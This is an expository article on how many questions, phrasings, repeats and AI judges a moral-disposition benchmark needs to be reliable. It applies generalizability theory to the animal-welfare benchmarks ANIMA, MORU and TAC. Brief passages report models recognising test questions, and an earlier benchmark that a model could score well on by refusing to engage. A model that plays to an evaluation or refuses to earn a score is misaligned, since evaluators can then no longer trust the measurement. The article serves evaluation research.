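# How Many Questions and Judges a Benchmark of Moral Dispositions Needs to Be Reliable

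## What reliability means for a moral benchmark

A moral disposition benchmark is a set of questions and a scoring rule meant to measure how an AI model tends to treat moral considerations. The model under test answers each question, usually a short scenario or a request for advice, and a judge scores the answer. The judge can be a person, but is more often another AI model working from written criteria. Scores typically cover several dimensions, such as compassion, fairness and epistemic humility (a readiness to admit what one does not know), along with a total. How far the scores can be trusted depends largely on how many questions the benchmark's builders write, how many ways they phrase them, how many answers they collect and how many judges they use.

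Suppose a benchmark of 40 questions gives one model 74 points out of 100 for compassion and another model 71. The first model may be more compassionate, but the difference could also come from the choice of questions. If a dozen of them concern bereavement, and the first model handles grief unusually well, a set with more questions about debt or addiction might reverse the order. The wording could also be responsible, since small changes in a prompt affect models differently. So could chance, because AI models usually choose their words partly at random and their answers vary between runs. Or the judge may prefer the first model's style. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, lists the same four mechanisms for AI evaluation in general and warns that adding questions does not help if the problem is disagreement between judges.

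### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measuring procedure gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. Validity is whether the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

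A measure of a moral trait can be reliable but far from valid. A compassion score might track the length of an answer, or the number of sympathetic phrases, and still rank the same models in the same order every time. AI judges also have systematic biases, such as favoring longer answers or whichever of two answers comes first. Such a bias pushes the verdict the same way on each run, so averaging repeated runs does not remove it, and two judges that share it will agree with each other. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) likewise treats whether a judge is correct, and whether the questions cover the concept, as validity questions that need outside evidence such as human labels.

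Whether a judge's bias counts as unreliability depends partly on the design. If only half the judges on a panel favour long answers, the preference appears as disagreement and counts as unreliability. No reliability figure will reveal the preference if all the judges share it.

### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory, the older account of reliability, treats an observed score (X) as a true score (T) plus a single error term (E). It can be used to estimate how much error there is but not where the error comes from, so it can't be used to choose between adding twenty questions and adding another judge. Generalizability theory gives each source of error its own term. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), shows this as a change from X = T + E to X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …. Lee Cronbach and three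 colleagues gave the theory its defining treatment in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan published a later extended treatment in 2001.

Brennan (2025) explains the theory's terms in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992, using the example of an invented investigator who wants to measure writing ability. The people whose writing she wants to compare are the objects of measurement. The essay prompts and the raters are facets, each a set of similar measurement conditions. All the prompts and raters she would accept make up a universe. A person's universe score, which replaces the true score of classical theory, is the average that person would get across the universe to which she wants to generalize. The investigator chooses the universe, so someone who would accept only schoolteachers as raters has a different universe and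 may get a different reliability from the same kind of test.

For a moral benchmark, the object of measurement is the model under test, and questions, phrasings and judges are facets. This assignment is a choice, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes a different one. It takes combinations of items and observations as its objects of measurement and treats AI models and prompts as facets, so differences between AI models count as part of the measuring instrument. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that earlier applications of the theory to AI evaluation mostly took the item as the object. They therefore addressed the quality of individual labels and left open whether a benchmark can separate one system from another. A coefficient from such a study should not be used as the reliability of a ranking of models.

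Researchers first run a generalizability study, or G study, in which they collect scores under varied conditions and estimate how much variation each source contributes. They then run a decision study, or D study, in which they use those estimates to project the reliability of other designs, with more questions, fewer judges or a different arrangement. G studies work best with a crossed design, in which every model answers every question and every judge scores every answer, because researchers can use the data to project the reliability of the largest number of other designs.

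### Splitting a score into its sources

For a crossed design with repeated scoring, Anand writes a single score as an overall average plus eight effects:

score = average + model + question + judge + model×question + model×judge + question×judge + model×question×judge + residual

The sign × marks an interaction, the part of a score that depends on a particular combination. The variance of each effect is its variance component. Averaging over n independent conditions divides a component by n, so the table below gives a divisor for each effect, where n_q is the number of questions, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of repeats.

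| Effect | Meaning for a compassion score | Divisor | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How compassionate the model is on average over the universe | none | Signal |
| Question | Some questions draw higher scores from every model | n_q | Error only against a fixed standard |
| Judge | Some judges are more lenient with every model | n_j | Error only against a fixed standard |
| Question×judge | A judge is lenient on one question, whoever answers it | n_q·n_j | Error only against a fixed standard |
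| Model×question | A model does unusually well or badly on one question | n_q | Error in both uses |
| Model×judge | A judge favours one model over others | n_j | Error in both uses |
| Model×question×judge | A judge reacts unusually to one model on one question | n_q·n_j | Error in both uses |
| Residual | The score changes when the same scoring happens again | n_q·n_j·n_r | Error in both uses |

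When the aim is to compare models with one another, the relevant quantity is the relative error variance:

relative error variance = σ²(model×question)/n_q + σ²(model×judge)/n_j + σ²(model×question×judge)/(n_q·n_j) + σ²(residual)/(n_q·n_j·n_r)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between models:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + relative error variance)

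In Brennan's writing test, the variance components are 0.25 for differences between writers, 0.15 for writer×prompt, 0.04 for writer×rater and 0.12 for the three-way interaction and residual combined. With three prompts and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and the coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. Adding prompts raises the coefficient faster than adding raters here because the largest error component is divided by the number of prompts. When a benchmark has a large model×judge component, adding judges helps more than adding questions. That component is divided only by the number of judges, so adding questions cannot raise a one-judge benchmark's reliability above a fixed ceiling.

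The same error variance gives the smallest gap worth taking seriously. Each model's average carries its own error, so the difference between two averages carries twice the variance, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96·√(2 × relative error variance)

For the writing test this comes to 0.83 points, while the standard deviation of the writers' universe scores is only 0.5, so six readings could separate only writers who differ greatly. The threshold is also lenient in another respect, since a true gap of exactly 0.83 points would produce an observed gap above the threshold only half the time.

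Anand prefers the minimum detectable difference to the coefficient as the main figure to report because the coefficient depends on the variance between systems, which even the 42 systems in that study (14 AI models, each in three prompt configurations) were too few to estimate well. The uncertainty interval on the detectable difference was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval on the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of all variation on three of four question sets. A moral benchmark could therefore have a high coefficient because it separates an old chatbot from a recent one, and still be unable to rank two recent ones.

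Stanford AIMS Lab considers a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90, on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of measurement, the typical error in one model's score, is 5·√(1 − 0.90), or about 1.6 points. By the formula above, the minimum detectable difference is then about 4.4 points. The compassion gap in the opening example, 74 to 71, would be too small to detect, even though a reliability of 0.90 is higher than many researchers would require.

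### Comparing models and meeting a standard

The relative error variance leaves out question difficulty and judge leniency because they cancel when two models are compared. If a scenario brings out compassionate answers in every model, it raises both models' averages by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The same is true of a judge who gives every model an extra half point. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) formalizes this by defining relative error in terms of deviations from the group's average, which already includes any effect the questions have on all the models.

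Shared errors cancel in a comparison between models only if the models face the same questions and the same judges. If someone scores a new model with this year's judge and compares the result with last year's published table, a difference in leniency between the two judges can't be distinguished from a difference between the models.

Nor does anything cancel when a score stands alone. A developer who announces that a model passes 90% of its compassion checks, or a buyer who requires a score of at least 80, is comparing the model with a fixed standard. An easy set of questions or a generous judge inflates that score directly. The error for such a claim is the absolute error variance:

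absolute error variance = relative error variance + σ²(question)/n_q + σ²(judge)/n_j + σ²(question×judge)/(n_q·n_j)

The dependability coefficient is calculated like the generalizability coefficient, but with the absolute error variance in place of the relative error variance. In the writing test, including differences in prompt difficulty and rater leniency raises the error variance from 0.09 to 0.12 and lowers the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.68.

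The extra terms can be much larger with AI judges. Messing had a panel of three AI judges decide whether 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, crossed safety lines. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Such differences don't affect the ranking of models if the same panel judges every model, but they directly affect estimates of how often a model is safe.

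The effect of absolute error also depends on where the pass mark is set. Brennan gives a version of the dependability coefficient that counts the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark as part of the signal. Even a rough instrument will sort models correctly if most of them score far from the pass mark, but if they cluster around it, a slightly stricter or more lenient judge can change which ones pass.

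### Fixed and random facets

Whether a facet contributes error depends on how far the conclusion is meant to generalize. A facet is random if the investigator could exchange its conditions for any other set of the same size, and fixed if the conditions in the study are the only ones of interest. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* compares ratings by older people with ratings by someone close to them on three occasions. The type of rater is a fixed facet, and occasion is a random one because the conclusions are meant to apply beyond those three occasions.

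Fixing a facet raises reliability. In Brennan's writing test, a second investigator who cares only about the three prompts in the test can count the writer×prompt variation as signal rather than error. This raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 with no change in the data, but the second investigator can no longer infer how the same people would write on other prompts.

Questions on a moral benchmark are almost always random in this sense, since hardly anyone wants to know only how compassionate a model is on 40 particular scenarios. There is more disagreement about judges. Messing models them as fixed, arguing that researchers choose judge models deliberately and generally don't seek conclusions about a population of judges. Anand models them as random draws from a universe of judges, and considers a reliability figure undetermined unless that universe is stated. The two approaches differ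 less in practice than the terms "fixed" and "random" suggest, because Messing's projected confidence intervals still include variation between judges. Messing concedes that these intervals are wider than necessary when the target is one fixed panel.

For moral traits, treating judges as random seems the better default. Most readers will take a published compassion score to be about the model, and reasonable judges differ on what compassion requires. Treating judges as fixed counts one judge's special liking for a model as a real property of that model. A claim about a fixed judge, such as "This judge, with this rubric, scores model A higher", is still legitimate.

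At least one facet must vary between replications. If every replication used the same conditions of every facet, there would be nothing to generalize to and all error would be zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical. A benchmark can come close to this by accident if it uses one judge, one list of questions and a setting that makes the model choose its most probable word each time. Its score will tend to be the same on every run, but that is no evidence of how the model would do with other questions or another judge.

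### Phrasings and sampled answers

The term that phrasing adds to the relative error variance depends on how the benchmark varies phrasing. If the same alternative instructions precede every question, phrasing is crossed with questions, and the added term is σ²(model×phrasing)/n_p, where n_p is the number of phrasings. Adding questions does not reduce this term. If each question has its own paraphrases, phrasing is nested within questions, because paraphrase 2 of one scenario is unrelated to paraphrase 2 of the next. The added term is then σ²(model×phrasing within question)/(n_q·n_p), which shrinks with more questions or more phrasings per question.

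A benchmark with a single phrasing also has these errors, but there is no way to estimate them separately. A model's reaction to one paraphrase of a question becomes part of the model×question term, which is at least counted as error. Its reaction to an instruction shared across questions becomes part of the model effect, so it looks like a real difference between models.

Treating phrasings as random also assumes that they are interchangeable, and the sources differ on which phrasings are. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats a plain prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as three draws from a universe of common strategies. Messing requires variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and mode of scoring, and warns that switching to step-by-step reasoning may change what the benchmark measures. The stricter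 rule suits moral questions because replacing "a friend" with "a colleague", or "what should I do?" with "is this permissible?", can change the moral problem, and a different answer would then not be an error.

Sampled answers are nested within both model and question. The second answer that model A gives to question 7 corresponds to nothing in particular among the answers of model B, so there is no shared "second answer" effect to cancel out, and the luck of the draw counts as error in every use of the score. Its divisor depends on who scores what:

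- If a model answers each question once and all judges score that answer, they all inherit the same lucky or unlucky draw. The variation hides in the model×question term, and neither more judges nor repeated scoring reduces it.
- If the benchmark collects n_a answers to each question, the part due to sampling falls to σ²(answer)/(n_q·n_a).
- If every act of scoring uses a fresh answer, the variation goes into the residual and shrinks with questions, judges and repeats together.

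A report that mentions only "three epochs" therefore doesn't show whether the question was asked again or the same answer was scored again, and these remove different errors. Some repetition is necessary in any case, because with one score per combination, a judge's peculiar reaction to one answer can't be separated from noise in that judge's scoring. Anand ran three repeats for this reason and found at first that 99.8% of the repeated cells were byte-for-byte identical. The service that passed requests to the judges was returning stored responses, and treating them as new scores would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

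### The Spearman–Brown formula

When questions are the only facet, all of this reduces to a rule that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If a test has reliability ρ, a test k times as long has reliability

ρ_k = k·ρ / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

The Spearman-Brown formula follows from the assumption that making a benchmark k times as long divides the error variance by k and leaves the signal variance unchanged. In Stanford AIMS Lab's illustration, a 50-question benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 reaches 0.89 at 100 questions and 0.94 at 200. The same gain requires a larger percentage increase in questions when reliability is already high. Brennan calculates that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more questions, and going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

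The rule is inaccurate once a second facet matters, because it divides all the error by k while real additions reduce only part of it. In a California science assessment, three raters scored pupils on five practical tasks. With five tasks and one rater, the generalizability coefficient was 0.70. Doubling the number of observations should raise it to 0.82 by Spearman–Brown. Doubling the tasks did give 0.82, but doubling the raters gave only 0.72, because the raters already agreed closely while pupils did well on some tasks and badly on others. The dependability coefficient was also higher for ten scores from ten tasks (0.80) than for fifteen scores from five tasks (0.70). We therefore cannot tell how much doubling the number of judgements improves a moral benchmark's reliability without knowing whether the questions or the judges were doubled.

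### Where 0.7 and 0.8 come from

Researchers commonly ask for a reliability of 0.7 or 0.8. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that a value of 0.7 means 70% of the variance reflects true differences and 30% is measurement error. The thresholds come largely from Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*, whose 1978 edition suggested about 0.70 for the early stages of research, about 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90 where important decisions depend on individual scores. Later users tended to cite the numbers without these conditions. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels traced several such rules to their supposed origins and found only partial truths behind them. The psychologist Baguley goes further and writes that statistical "magic" numbers are always wrong, though occasionally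 useful.

The cutoff chosen for reliability can largely determine how many measurements a study needs. Brennan describes blood pressure research in which Llabre and colleagues apparently aimed for a dependability of about 0.80. In the laboratory, one systolic reading was enough, with a dependability of 0.84. Readings at home varied much more, and the researchers recommended at least six, which gave 0.79. A standard of 0.70 would have required four home readings.

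A reliability of 0.8 means that the typical error is half as large as the typical difference between a model's universe score and the average. This is less precise than it sounds, because the minimum detectable difference is then about 1.4 standard deviations of the models' universe scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution, only about a third of randomly chosen pairs of models differ by more than that. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) objects on similar grounds to the advice that a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 makes a test precise enough for individuals, and directs readers to the standard error of measurement.

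How much error is tolerable depends on the use. In an example from the measurement theorist Michael Kane that Brennan quotes, a bathroom scale doesn't need to be accurate to within an ounce, but an error of an ounce is unacceptable in a laboratory scale for tissue samples. Similarly, a developer can screen out plainly callous models with a reliability coefficient that is too low for ranking the five most compassionate ones.

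## The case for a short question set asked many times

Some builders of moral benchmarks carefully write a few dozen questions and ask the model each one many times. Repetition averages out chance variation in the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, and a short list lets the builders check every question by hand. The most developed examples come from Sentient Futures and its partner Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that trains and tests AI models for compassion, particularly towards animals.

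### ANIMA

Animal Norms In Moral Assessment, or ANIMA, measures how well a model reasons about animal welfare. CaML and Sentient Futures released it in late 2025 as Animal Harm Benchmark 2.0 and renamed it in May 2026 to avoid confusion with another group's benchmark. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) introduces it as a set of 26 questions with 13 scoring dimensions. In one question, a city wants to relocate a colony of foxes from a park. In another, a farmer with 1,200 acres of corn asks about the technical details, timing and regulations for spraying against aphids. The farmer never mentions animal welfare, so the model has to raise it.

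The judge, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gives each answer a pass or a fail on every dimension that applies to the question. For the farmer's question, these are harm minimization, actionability and contextual welfare salience, which means noticing harm to animals that the user has not mentioned. The 26 questions involve 92 of these checks. A question's score is the share of its checks that the answer passes, and the total score is the average over questions, so a single check counts for more on a question with three dimensions than on one with five.

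Brazilek and Tidmarsh asked each model the full set of questions 30 times, which produced 780 answers and 2,760 verdicts per model. They report a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points in the total score.

Each repeat involves both a new answer and a new verdict, and the judge can add considerable noise. In one published verdict on the question "Do bivalves have feelings?", the judge reasoned that the answer technically met part of the criterion, then failed the answer. Another run could easily go the other way. Over 30 runs, a borderline answer like this gets an average score between 0 and 1, which describes it more fairly than either verdict alone.

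A standard error of 0.3 after 30 runs implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3·√30, or 1.6 points. If runs are independent, other numbers of repeats would give the following precision for a model like theirs, with the same questions and the same judge throughout:

| Repeats | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
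| 3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The gain from extra repeats shrinks quickly. Going from 5 to 30 repeats takes six times as much computation and lowers the detectable difference by only 1.2 points. In February 2026 the maintainers cut the default from ten repeats to five. *ANIMA*, the benchmark's documentation page in the Inspect Evals test collection, recommends at least five.

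Version 2.1 of ANIMA added 88 questions, mostly in languages other than English, and in March 2026 version 2.2 replaced five questions that models seemed to recognise as a test. Brazilek and Tidmarsh put the expanded set at 115 questions, while *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports 114, of which 30 are in English. At five repeats, 114 questions produce 570 answers, not far below the 780 of the original design. ANIMA has thus moved some way from that design, and now spreads its answers over more than four times as many questions.

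### MORU and TAC

CaML built a companion benchmark, Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty (MORU), to check whether a model trained to care about animals is also compassionate towards others. It developed from an earlier 15-question test of compassion towards humans. Inspect Evals' *MORU* lists 67 questions, each in English, Malay and Hindi, for a total of 201. About half concern a researcher who has found alien organisms in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. The rest deal with digital minds, trade-offs between an AI's values and its capabilities, and people in vulnerable situations. MORU has 16 dimensions, again with pass-or-fail verdicts.

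The published results average the scores that two judges, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave to every answer. Each model answered every question three times, giving 603 answers per model. The launch post, CaML's *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion*, gives "statistical stability" as the reason for the three repeats. Total scores ran from 67.6% to 84.4%, but seven of the ten models scored between 67% and 75%, close enough that a few points of noise could change their order.

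*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) presents a third benchmark, Travel Agent Compassion (TAC), with an even shorter list of 13 handwritten scenarios. In each one, a model with booking tools chooses an outing for a customer who has not mentioned animals. Each scenario has four variants, which keep the same options but change their prices, ratings or order. Running each variant three times gives 156 observations per model. A program checks which ticket the model bought, so TAC has no judge error.

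### Arguments for repeating a short set

ANIMA's question list is short partly because its makers had seen the problems of a long one. Version 1.0 of the Animal Harm Benchmark, built by a different team, combined text from the internet with templates such as "what should we do with [animal]?". According to Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, these questions missed the complexity of real decisions, and the test ran too slowly for frequent use. Its scoring also let a model do well by refusing to engage. A good replacement question should be harder to game, reward reasoning over refusal, describe a realistic situation and avoid looking like a test. A builder can check each of 26 questions against those requirements. Hundreds of variations on a template may add little, since a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well too.

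Repeating the questions also reduces the effect of inconsistent answers from AI models. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* says that a model asked the same question ten times may give ten different answers, varying much more than a human respondent would. A single pass through 26 questions would partly measure luck. Sentient Futures reports that scores were quite consistent over 30 repeats, but at a temperature of 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's standard error is more informative because they ran their models at a temperature of 1, which keeps that randomness.

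A short question set also costs less to produce because there are fewer questions to write. Each new question needs a plausible scenario, a choice of dimensions and a check that models do not recognize it as a test, and in a multilingual benchmark it also needs translations. The cost of running the benchmark depends on the number of answers, so 156 questions asked five times would cost about as much to run as 26 questions asked 30 times. Manifund's *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models*, a funding request for the public leaderboard, budgets $600 a year for all the answers and verdicts on two benchmarks with two judges, at about two new models a month, or roughly $25 per model.

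The best argument for a short set is that the choice of questions adds no error if a developer wants to know only how a model answers these 26 questions. The questions are then a fixed facet, and the remaining random error comes from variation in the model's wording and the judge's scoring, both of which repeats reduce. A company can reasonably take this view if it runs the same list before and after each round of training to see whether its model's answers have changed.

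ANIMA is mostly meant to support a broader claim than that, about how a model would respond to questions nobody has asked it yet. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose questions that require a model to generalise to unfamiliar scenarios, and they present the benchmark as a way to tell deeply held values from shallow imitation. When the maintainers replaced five questions with alternatives for the same dimensions, they also treated the old and new questions as interchangeable samples from a larger pool. For TAC, Brazilek and colleagues explicitly treat the 13 scenarios, rather than the 156 observations, as the effective sample size for anything that varies by scenario, and they name a larger scenario set as their highest priority.

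### A calibration test

A benchmark can give precise scores that do not correspond to anything. In early 2026 an independent tester checked the 26-question version of ANIMA for this problem, using Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The tester made versions of the model with known differences in attitude, then checked whether the scores ranked them correctly, whether the most extreme versions reached the ends of the scale, and whether gaps in score matched gaps in attitude.

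To make a version of the model that disregards animals, the tester instructed it to be a "speciesist chatbot", but it showed somewhat more concern for animals, presumably because the word triggered its safety training. Instructing it to be an orthodox Cartesian dualist worked better, since Descartes regarded animals as machines without minds. To create subtler differences, the tester used context distillation, which trains a model to answer without an instruction as it would have answered with one. The tester used about 1,000 short first-person remarks, such as praise for a leather jacket, and held back a sixth of them for checking.

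The tester then read all five versions' replies to 12 prompts. Both instructed versions showed the intended outlook on 11 prompts. The trained versions showed it on only four, all close to the training material. The version trained towards dualism was also ambiguous and sometimes questioned Descartes's view of animals, so the tester reclassified it as a near-copy of the original model that should get a similar score.

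Each version then went through the benchmark 20 times, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Expected position | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to be a Cartesian dualist | Bottom of the scale | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) |
| Trained towards dualism | Same as the original | Nearly identical to the original |
| Original model | Middle of the scale | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) |
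| Trained towards antispeciesism | Slightly above the original | 0.82 (0.81–0.84) |
| Instructed to be an antispeciesist | Top of the scale | 0.84 (0.83–0.86) |

The order was right, and the near-copy scored almost the same as the original. The benchmark also detected the slight effect of the antispeciesist training, a three-point difference that run-to-run noise would be very unlikely to produce (p = 0.0002). The tester had seen no trace of this training in the three prompts that most resembled ordinary requests for help. This is good evidence that a short set with many repeats suits a developer who wants to know whether a change in training moved a model in the right direction.

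The scale itself performed much worse. Two versions that the tester had designed as opposites scored only 28 points apart. The original model, which expressed concern for animals on just one of the 12 prompts and recommended pig leather, scored 0.79. Its score is about 0.82 when the two extremes are rescaled to 0 and 1, but the tester had expected between 0.3 and 0.7. The slightly altered antispeciesist version also scored closer to the top than to the original, although its replies were much more like the original's. A three-point gap near the top of the scale may therefore reflect a larger or smaller difference in attitude than the same gap lower down.

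The tester considers scores much above 0.84 unrealistic for a widely used model, partly because the criteria require so much. For example, to get a full score on a question about a caged pet bird, the model must give evidence that birds are sentient. The makers disagree. They found that models come close to a perfect score when they see the criteria in advance, and take this as a sign that a perfect score is both desirable and achievable. This result is compatible with the tester's view, since a model that has seen the criteria can meet them whether or not the user would find that helpful. Either way, the questions and the scoring rule compress the scores, so a hundred more repeats would only measure the same compressed scores more precisely.

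The test covered one model, one judge and the English questions, and the replies were read only informally. Its significance tests compare runs of the same 26 questions, so they support the conclusion that the antispeciesist training changed answers to those questions, but they do not show how large the change would be on other questions.

### What repeats leave untouched

The later expansion of ANIMA shows how much scores can depend on which questions are asked. On version 2.0, with 26 questions, Qwen3-32B scored 0.79 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76. On version 2.1, with the additional languages, Qwen3-32B scored 0.71 and fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.73. Qwen3-32B's drop of 0.08 was several times the margin of error from its 20 repeats.

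The tester looked at the lowest-scoring answers and attributed them mainly to Qwen3-32B's weak command of rare languages such as Tibetan and Icelandic. If that is right, the drop is poor evidence about the model's attitude to animals, and someone interested only in English conversations can ignore it. But the narrow interval around 0.79 did not show that another reasonable set of questions would produce a different ranking, and repeats cannot show this because they all use the same questions.

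Seawell and colleagues calculate uncertainty in a way that accounts for the choice of questions. They compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, one trained further on general helpfulness data and the other on computer code. On the 30 English questions of ANIMA, with three repeats, the helpfulness version scored 35.7% and the code version 65.2%. The 95% interval for the difference, based on how much it varied from question to question, ran from 19 to 40 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5. If answers varied between repeats only as much as in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model, a standard error based on the three repeats alone would have been about 1.3. The wider interval still excludes zero, but an interval of the same width around a five-point gap would include it.

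Repeats also don't show whether a judge's consistent leanings are correct. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their judge's agreement with human experts, and they call such a study a priority. When asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Claude Haiku chose the boar because of its role in the ecosystem, and the judge failed the answer on prejudice avoidance. A reader of the launch post saw no worrying prejudice in the answer, but one of the makers defended the verdict. Thirty more verdicts from the same judge would show how consistently it applies its interpretation of the criterion, but not whether that interpretation is correct.

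A judge's bias can also affect comparisons between models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained copies of Llama on documents that three different AI models had written from the same template. The copy trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's broad training in following instructions makes it a better source of such documents. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, and may have given higher scores to a model that had learned to write like it. The differences were highly significant across repeats (p < 0.001), but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because either could produce consistent differences.

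The same questions and the same judge can give a different result on another occasion. On the 67 English questions of MORU, with five repeats, Seawell and colleagues found that the code-trained model led the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 points. In a second run, with all three languages and three repeats, the lead disappeared. They attribute this mainly to the Hindi questions, on which the code-trained model did worse, but its lead on the English questions alone also fell, to 2.8 points. Chance variation in the answers is unlikely to explain a drop of almost 23 points, because the standard error of the change would be about 6 points even if every answer varied as much as a score between 0 and 1 can. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as a setting or the version of a model. More repeats within either run would have given a more precise estimate of a gap that the other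 run did not reproduce.

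## The case for more questions and more phrasings

The main alternative to repeating a short set is to write more questions. Another author with ANIMA's aims would have written a different 26 questions, and a model would have scored somewhat higher or lower on them. On this view, a benchmark's questions are a sample from all the situations that could test a disposition, so any claim about the disposition carries sampling error that repeating the same questions cannot remove.

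### Performance on these questions and on others like them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, put this view into formulas that later work builds on. Miller treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

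Scores vary between questions because some questions bring out better answers than others, and within a question because the answer changes from one repeat to the next. Asking each question K times divides only the within-question variance by K, so further repeats change very little once that part is small. In Miller's example, answers either pass or fail, and the chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a generalizability analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

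Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation within questions. In the same example, the model would always pass a question it had passed 60% of the time and always fail one it had passed 40% of the time. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then no smaller than with a single answer per question at the normal temperature, and repeating questions can no longer reduce it.

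*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that the same percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions like them. The two estimates are usually close, but the interval around generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for the choice of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

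Whether results vary more between questions or between repeated answers to the same question depends on the subject. In NIST's tests, models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles. On word problems about tables, a model's results were fairly consistent for any one question but varied a lot between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the pattern was the reverse. An evaluator collecting more answers would do better to add new table problems than to repeat old ones, but could usefully repeat the logic questions.

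One objection is that builders write moral scenarios deliberately instead of drawing them at random, and a deliberate spread over topics can represent a domain better than a random sample of the same size. But builders can also overlook whole kinds of situation, and a standard error calculated from the questions they wrote does not account for those omissions. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so produces estimates that are precise but incomplete.

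### How large the error is

The standard error of 0.3 points that Brazilek and Tidmarsh report for ANIMA covers only the variation between runs. Suppose that a model's average scores on the 26 questions have a standard deviation of 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is an assumption. The standard error from the choice of questions is then

0.30/√26 = 0.059, or 5.9 points

The error from the choice of questions is about twenty times the error that remains after 30 repeats, and the two combined come to 5.9 points. A score of 79% would so have a 95% interval from about 67% to 91%. Reducing the error from the choice of questions to 0.3 points would take 10,000 questions.

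Even these numbers are approximate, because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such methods estimate uncertainty poorly for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Comparisons between models are more precise if both models answer the same questions, because differences in difficulty cancel. If both models' question scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

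0.30·√(2·(1 − r)/n)

The table gives the resulting errors in points, with enough repeats to make run-to-run variation negligible.

| Questions | Standard error of one model's score | Minimum detectable difference, separate question sets | Same questions, r = 0.5 | Same questions, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

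The assumed figures seem realistic. Seawell and colleagues compared two versions of Llama on 30 ANIMA questions, and their interval implied that the question-to-question gap between the models had a standard deviation of a little under 0.30. A standard deviation of 0.30 for each model's scores, with a correlation of about 0.5 between them, would produce about the same variation in the gap.

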